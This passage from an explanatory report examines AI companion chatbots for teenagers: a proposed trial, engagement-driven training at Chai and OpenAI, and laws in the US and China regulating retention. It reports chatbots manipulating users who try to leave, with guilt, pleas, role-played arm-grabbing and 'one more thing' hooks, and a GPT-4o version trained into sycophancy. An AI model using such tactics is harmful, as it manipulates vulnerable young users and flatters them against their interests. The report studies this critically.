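| Months 1 to 9 | Short questions each month on liking, wanting, people and other chatbots; regular safety checks |
| Month 10 | The companions and tool-like chatbots pause for two weeks, and everyone repeats the task in the second week |
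| Month 16 | Everyone repeats the task and the questions, having used whatever chatbots they liked since the pause |

The last test matters because the benefit of fading may appear late, as it did among the medical students learning CPR.

The researchers should publish in advance what would count as success. A sensible rule is that teenagers with the fading companion must do better on the task than those with the ordinary one, without having noticeably less support from people. The researchers would record minutes of use but wouldn't judge success by them. They should also analyze everyone assigned to a group, including those who quit, because a trial that left out the 100 hurt users in the invented cohort would miss the harm done to them.

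The conditions that suspend fading for Hanna, such as a crisis or a bereavement, would also suspend it for an individual teenager in the trial, and someone from the trial would contact them the same day. An independent board could also compare the groups every two months and withdraw a version from a whole group if crises seemed more common with it. Crises are rare, so the board would have to act on a worrying trend without waiting for proof. It should be slower to end the trial over early good results, since an advantage at two months might be gone by the summer.

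A trial with minors could start from the safeguards Kirk and colleagues used with adults. Every conversation had a button that ended it and alerted the researchers, and participants received educational material each week and a full explanation at the end. Participants used the button only for technical problems, which is reassuring about those adults. But a distressed thirteen-year-old may not press it, so a trial with minors would also need a person to check on them.

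Both the teenager and a parent would normally have to agree to the trial. The researchers should tell the teenager plainly that her companion may start to do less for her, and let her leave without telling her parents why. Where the law allows, an ethics committee might let older teenagers who hide their chatbots from their parents answer anonymous questionnaires without parental permission. Researchers could then at least learn how these teenagers differ from those in the trial. Withdrawing a child's companion when no adult at home knows the child has one would be much harder to justify.

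Privacy needs care because these conversations may be the most private thing a teenager writes. Researchers don't need to read them. Software on her phone could count how often she makes her own attempt and how often she asks for a draft, then send researchers only the totals. A program that checks for danger could also run on the phone, though it would miss some cases.

Confidentiality can't be absolute. In studies covered by *Systemization of Knowledge*, children and experts feared that telling parents what a child had disclosed, without the child's permission, would make children hold back in future. But children also thought a chatbot shouldn't handle immediate danger alone. The researchers should therefore tell each teenager, before she joins the study, what would make them break confidence and whom they would contact. If the danger is at home, they shouldn't contact the parent who signed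 the consent form.

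## Protecting the goal from the incentive to retain users

Even if a trial shows that a companion helps young people manage without it, the company could change the companion a month later. Most companies earn more from users who stay, so they have an incentive to make changes that raise retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Those changes can undermine the goal of making the companion less needed, even if nobody at the company decides to abandon that goal.

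### How retention gets into a companion

Revenue is the most obvious reason for a company to retain users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked at six companion apps that earn their income mainly from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. A company earns subscription income for each month a user stays, and its advertising income grows with the time users spend in the app.

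Managers then set targets for their staff that are tied to income, such as a number of daily users. To reach a target, staff run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of the product to randomly chosen groups and keep the version with the better results. A company can also train its model on signals of whether people kept talking.

A/B tests and training can make a companion harder to leave even if no one intends it. Suppose one version tells a girl "Good luck with Maya tomorrow", and another tells her "Come and tell me how it goes!" The second will probably bring more girls back the next day, so a team that judges versions by return visits will choose it. After fifty such choices, the companion may be very good at getting girls to come back.

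### An early chatbot trained on engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), from the companion app company Chai Research, is an unusually open account of training a chatbot to hold people's attention. The researchers started with GPT-J, a small language model by today's standards, which they had trained further on novels. Instead of paying people to rate its replies, they used what users did next as the rating.

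In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least a set number of further messages. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict this from millions of past conversations. Each time a user wrote something, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest score. If $S$ is the set of drafts, the chosen reply is

$$r^{*} = \underset{r \in S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(\text{the user keeps talking} \mid r, \text{ the conversation so far}).$$

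This formula doesn't measure whether the conversation helps the user. If a boy talks until two in the morning because he can't face school, the reward model learns to score the replies highly.

Irvine and colleagues tested the method on Chai's users and found that it lengthened conversations by up to 70%. They also tested three reward models on new users over thirty days. One predicted whether the user would keep talking, another whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the last whether both would happen.

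| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model. If that chatbot kept 100 of every 1,000 new users active on day 30, the best version would keep about 130.

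The second row matters most for protecting young users. Choosing replies by whether users accept them raised retention twice as much as choosing replies that kept people talking, though it hardly lengthened conversations. Acceptance looks like a measure of quality, and some of the gain may be harmless, because people also return to a product that has improved. But a company could stop training on conversation length and still end up with a companion that users find harder to leave.

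In the experiment, Irvine and colleagues also delayed each reply. A one-second delay made conversations 3% shorter, and a two-second delay made them 6% shorter. A companion that gave a teenager time to think before it answered would probably do worse in the company's tests for that reason alone.

### How return visits shaped ChatGPT in 2025

Companies that make general assistants face the same pressure to retain users. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that in early 2023 the company began to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some staff found this strange because they had until then judged their work by whether it impressed people. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important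 measure of success.

In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing a new version of GPT-4o, the model most users got by default. In A/B tests, users preferred a candidate called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and flattered people too much. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. Users immediately complained about the flattery, and by that Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it.

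OpenAI's staff traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to replies users liked. Two of the routes had therefore worked together, because training made the model flattering and the A/B test favoured the flattering version. The tone team noticed the problem in time, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy yet, so the team had only its judgment to counter good numbers. Withdrawing HH didn't fully solve the problem, because OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also described as too sycophantic.

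In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI tells users that "less time in the product is a sign it worked", and that the company cares more about whether they did what they came for than about time or clicks. But it also pays attention to whether they return "daily, weekly, or monthly", and hopes that people who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe long term.

These aims fit together well for someone who wants help with lab results, but badly for the hypothetical fourteen-year-old who has her companion approve every message before she sends it. She would count as a success by all of these measures because she comes back every day, does what she came to do, and leaves quickly.

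The pressure to retain users returned within months. GPT-5, released that August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions, but some people missed the older model's warmth. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI has since written new principles for its models and built a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, so these events are a poor guide to how it chooses models now. They do show that a company can set its staff a target that conflicts with a good aim it stated two months earlier.

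### Guilt and curiosity at the moment of leaving

The incentive is clearest in how companions respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Across three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share was over half among some of the longest conversations. A company therefore often gets a signal that the user is about to leave.

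The researchers then tested six apps. For each, a language model played the user for four exchanges and said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies per app, and two of them independently judged whether each reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
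| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average across the first five was 37.4%. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to need the user, demanding an answer, hinting at something the user would miss by leaving, and role-playing physical restraint.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms actively exploit goodbyes, but their audit shows only how the chatbots behaved and can't establish that anyone planned it. A character that plays a jealous lover may beg the user to stay because people do that in fiction. Chai, which had published its method of training for engagement, also had the lowest rate of the five, so such training doesn't always lead to pleading. Still, the company's intentions make little difference to a thirteen-year-old who is trying to go to bed.

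An experiment tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave a randomly chosen reply, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time people stayed | Further messages they sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember?" and a plea to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
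| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint at not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The largest reported effect was a 14-fold increase in engagement. The hint of one more thing made people curious, and the more forceful replies made some of them angry enough to write back. Many others replied out of politeness, and enjoyment wasn't what kept people talking. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and some reassured the chatbot as they went.

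A minute and a half is a small loss, and the experiment doesn't show that anyone came back more often or became dependent. The participants were adults who had only just started using the chatbot. A teenager who has talked to the same character for a year may feel more guilt, or may have learned to ignore it.

The risk of losing customers won't reliably deter companies from using these tactics either. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a scale of 0 to 100, the arm-grabbing reply scored 74 and an ordinary ending scored 46. The curiosity hook, which had kept people longest, scored 43. A company that tracked both effects would drop the crude tactics and keep the curiosity hook.

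A California Legislature analysis describes companions that also send inactive users messages such as "I miss you".

### What it costs a company when a user leaves

To get an idea of the size of the incentive, suppose a companion costs \$10 a month and the company spends \$2 a month per user to run it. One girl learns what she wanted to learn and leaves after 4 months, while another stays for 24. After running costs, the company makes \$32 from the first girl and \$192 from the second.

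| | Leaves after 4 months | Stays for 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription income | \$40 | \$240 |
| Running costs | \$8 | \$48 |
| Left for the company | \$32 | \$192 |

The girl who leaves early brings in \$160 less. If the company spends more than \$32 per user on advertising, it loses money on each user who leaves early because they no longer need the companion.

Referrals could close the gap if the girl who leaves recommends the companion to her friends. Each friend who also stays four months is worth \$32, so she would have to bring in five whom the company wouldn't have reached otherwise. She needs fewer if her friends recruit others in turn. Suppose each user brings in $r$ new ones on average, with $r$ below 1. One user then leads to $1 + r + r^2 + \dots = 1/(1-r)$ users in all, herself included, and the company breaks even with the 24-month user when

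$$\frac{32}{1-r} = 192, \qquad \text{so } r = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Five new users for every six is a lot to expect. The girl who stays for two years may also recruit friends, which would raise the figure. A company that depended on referrals would also have a reason to pester teenagers to recruit one another.

A completion fee is a payment the company receives when a user reaches her goal. If everyone who left after four months qualified, a fee of \$160 each would be enough. If only one in four had come to manage better and so qualified, as in the earlier hypothetical group of a thousand, the fee would have to be \$640.

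A public payer, such as a school or health service, could add \$40 a month to the subscription for the four months, but this would make the companion five times as expensive. It would be better to buy a place that pupils use in turn than an account for each pupil. If a school pays \$10 a month for one place over two years, the company gets the same \$192, and six pupils can use the companion for four months each. The company then loses nothing when a pupil leaves, as long as another is waiting.

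The difference is smaller for an average user, because companion apps lose many of their users over time. If nine in ten users would have left after four months anyway, a companion that helped the tenth leave then too would cost the company an average of only \$16 per user. But the whole loss comes from the users who would have stayed longest, so the company has the strongest reason to keep them. They may include the most dependent users, whom the goal most concerns.

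### Paying for something other than staying

Payment for outcomes is attractive because it rewards a company when users improve rather than when they stay. But the company could earn the fees by enrolling confident teenagers who would have improved anyway, by drilling users for the test, or by declaring them finished and closing their accounts. A payer could prevent much of this by paying only for gains shown in a randomised trial like the one outlined earlier. The company would then wait more than a year to be paid, which a small company may be unable to afford. It would also earn nothing for providing companionship to a chronically ill girl, so a payer that valued this would have to pay for it separately.

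If schools or health services buy the companion, the company's income no longer depends on keeping each child. But these buyers may judge the companion by how many pupils log in, because that is the easiest evidence to get, and the company would then have an incentive to retain users so that its contracts are renewed. It could also offer pupils a paid version for home use as soon as their school account ends. A contract can forbid this and require trial results before renewal. A health service may be the better buyer, because it already expects treatment to end and is used to asking for clinical evidence, whereas a school might be tempted to buy a companion instead of hiring a counsellor.

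Both arrangements put an institution between the young person and the product. A boy who confides in a chatbot because he doesn't want anyone at school to know may avoid one that his school provides.

### Changing who owns the company, and what it can learn from

A nonprofit has no shareholders who would gain from retention, but it still needs income. A charity funded by subscriptions loses the same \$160 when a girl leaves early, and one funded by grants may have to show its funders a growing number of users.

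The only evidence on ownership in the audit of goodbyes comes from Flourish, whose 200 replies included no manipulation. Flourish is a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose that may still make a profit. It was also the only one of the six that offered no paid extras, and its makers designed it for well-being, so its good result could come from its focus on well-being, its lack of paid extras or its ownership. OpenAI's history is less encouraging, because it began as a nonprofit in 2015 and released HH six months before it adopted a new for-profit structure in October 2025.

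Keeping engagement data out of training would rule out Chai's method. The rule has to cover users' reactions to individual replies as well as return visits, because Chai raised retention by predicting whether users would accept a reply, and OpenAI's model learned flattery from replies that users liked. Even a company that trained on none of these signals could produce ten versions of a companion and release the one that users returned to most, which would have the same effect as training, only more slowly. A rule for young users would therefore also have to cover how the company chooses between versions. The company could still use return visits to notice that an update had upset people, but not to decide which version to release.

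Banning all feedback would go too far, because a companion needs feedback to learn when it has misunderstood a young user or given bad advice. Independent raters could provide some of it by judging conversations that users have agreed to share, though this would cost more than counting clicks.

### Outside audit and a duty of loyalty

An auditor could enforce such a rule, but only with access to the company's records. The test of 1,200 goodbyes shows that outsiders can learn a lot just by using an app, but they can't see whether the company rejected a gentler version because fewer people returned to it. An auditor needs to see managers' targets, A/B test results and the reasons for each release. At OpenAI, such records would have included the tone team's objections to HH.

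Companies can weaken an audit by choosing and paying a friendly auditor, defining the questions narrowly, or discussing how often users return in meetings without minutes. An audit also goes out of date when the company next updates its model. A regulator could appoint the auditors, charge the companies for them, and require a new audit whenever a company changes its model.

A duty of loyalty would legally require a company to put the user's interests ahead of its own, much as a trustee must when managing a child's inheritance. Its advantage is that it would cover tactics nobody has thought to ban. For example, if a company found that its companion kept girls talking longest by mentioning a secret at bedtime, the duty would apply even if legislators had not foreseen that tactic.

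A legal duty to act in "the user's interests" is weak because companies can dispute what those interests are. A company could tell a court that a lonely boy is better off talking to his companion every evening, and for some boys that may be true. A court would also struggle to tell whether a company made a design choice for the user or for profit without seeing its records, so the duty depends on an audit or on lawsuits that force companies to hand over documents. The duty would be strongest where a company kept a feature after its own tests had shown that the feature raised retention and hurt users.

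### Whether anyone could check a promise to be deleted

Hinge, a dating app owned by Match Group, advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", but it earns money from subscriptions while people are still looking for a partner. This makes it a useful comparison for a company that promises to make its AI companion less needed.

Hinge's slogan, "designed to be deleted," at least refers to something the company can count. But people delete a dating app because they have met someone, given up, or moved to another app, and Hinge's owner, Match Group, owns several others, including Tinder. Hinge has also asked users whether they went on a date with a match and would want to see that person again. This is a better measure, but answering is voluntary and the company holds the data. To check the promise, an outsider would have to know how many people who deleted Hinge were in a relationship some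 months later, and how many similar people found one without using Hinge.

A promise to make a companion less needed is harder to check than a dating app's promise to help people find a partner. People usually know whether they are in a relationship, but a fourteen-year-old may not know whether she has become better at repairing quarrels. Hanna, the invented fifteen-year-old, might manage all her hard conversations alone and still keep the app for company, so deletion isn't the right sign of success. Happy couples also advertise a dating app for free by telling people how they met, while few teenagers will want to tell their friends that a chatbot taught them to apologise.

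A company could make its promise checkable by announcing beforehand which of a young person's abilities it expects the companion to improve, by when and compared with what, and by letting outside researchers hold the results. Without these steps, parents would have little way to tell whether "designed to be needed less" was more than marketing.

### What the laws require

Several governments have begun to regulate how companions retain users, but the first American law to come close to doing so lost that provision before it passed. An early version of California's SB 243 would have required companies to prevent chatbots from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and to undergo regular outside audits, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Trade groups opposed the bill. The California Legislature later replaced the engagement clause with a requirement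 to tell users they are talking to a machine.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users, take measures against sexually explicit material for minors, and remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. It requires neither audits nor limits on engagement, so a companion can send the reminder and then beg the user to stay.

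Washington and Oregon followed in March 2026 with laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) compared them with California's and considers Washington's the most prescriptive. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. It lists eight, including prompting a minor to return for companionship, praising her excessively to foster attachment, simulating distress when she wants to leave, and suggesting that she needs to come back often. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the chatbot must also remind minors every hour that it isn't human, compared with every three hours for adults.

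The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) bars a companion from using guilt or simulated loneliness when a minor wants to leave. It also bars the companion from simulating emotional dependence on the user, but doesn't mention the user's dependence on the companion. The law covers only systems that remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustain a personal dialogue. A company could therefore avoid it by removing the unprompted questions, although that would also make the companion easier to stop using.

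China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarises them article by article. Companies may not offer minors virtual partners or family members, and children under 14 need a guardian's consent to use other companions. Minors get a special mode with time limits. When any user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly.

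| Law | Words that bear on engagement or dependence | Would it bar "before you go, one more thing"? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | None in the final text | No |
| Washington HB 2225 | Bars promoting "exclusive reliance on the AI companion chatbot for emotional support" | Perhaps, as discouraging a break |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Bars rewards or affirmations aimed at "maximizing the time during which the user engages" | Probably not, since it arouses curiosity and not guilt |
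| China's measures, in Latham & Watkins' summary | Companies must not design services to "replace real social interactions" or "induce addiction" | Yes; they "must not obstruct exit through continued interaction" |

The American laws therefore apply least clearly to the most effective way to delay a goodbye. Legislators wrote about appeals to guilt and loneliness, which are easy to recognise as manipulation. China's rule works better here because it concerns what the service does when a user leaves, regardless of which emotion the service appeals to.

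*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, September 2026) compares the laws of twelve states, including California, Washington and Oregon. All twelve require companies to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users in crisis. Ten add protections for minors, which generally include reasonable measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependency. The exceptions are Rhode Island's law and New York's original companion law, though New York has since passed S9051B, which has much stricter rules for minors. Connecticut goes further than most states by forbidding companies to offer minors a companion if they could reasonably foresee that it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Under that standard, a company can't defend itself by pointing to the measures it took.

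The four laws in the table and the duties that Tobey and colleagues describe across the twelve states forbid some ways of increasing a young person's reliance, but none of them requires that reliance to fall. A companion that wrote every one of Hanna's messages for three years without asking her to stay could comply with all of them. China's rules come closest to requiring less reliance, since companies must respond when a user shows signs of excessive dependence, but the response is a pop-up saying that the content comes from an AI, together with reminders after every two hours of continuous use.

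Omitting a legal duty to reduce reliance is probably wise, since such a duty would have the same flaw as a target of less use and might also lead companies to turn away chronically ill users. Some existing rules could already hinder fading. In Washington, asking Hanna to come back and report on a hard conversation might count as prompting her to return for support. Oregon bars a system of affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior", and a strict reading would cover praise for writing her own draft. But neither law stops a companion from remembering what she could do last month, so both leave far more room for fading than New York's S9051B.

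Penalties also have to exceed the income from retaining users. Oregon lets people who have suffered a loss or injury sue for at least \$1,000 per violation, more than six times the \$160 of extra income in the example. But to sue, a teenager would have to recognise the violation, show that it injured her and find a lawyer. Chinese fines reach only about \$30,000 even when a violation endangers someone's life or health, which is less than the extra income from 190 users who stay for two years.

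*Kids' AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms of Harm* (Weiner, 2026) argues that changing companies' business models will require large civil penalties and comprehensive privacy law. China's rules already include some privacy protection, requiring companies to get separate consent before they train models on sensitive personal information from users' chats. The rules also let officials stop a service from registering new users or close it, which is a stronger threat than a fine. Around the time the rules took effect, the state news agency Xinhua (2026) reported that the major platforms Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao had announced they were suspending their AI agent features. If the rules were the reason, the companies chose to withdraw the features rather than redesign them, and users who had grown attached to an agent lost it suddenly instead of gradually.
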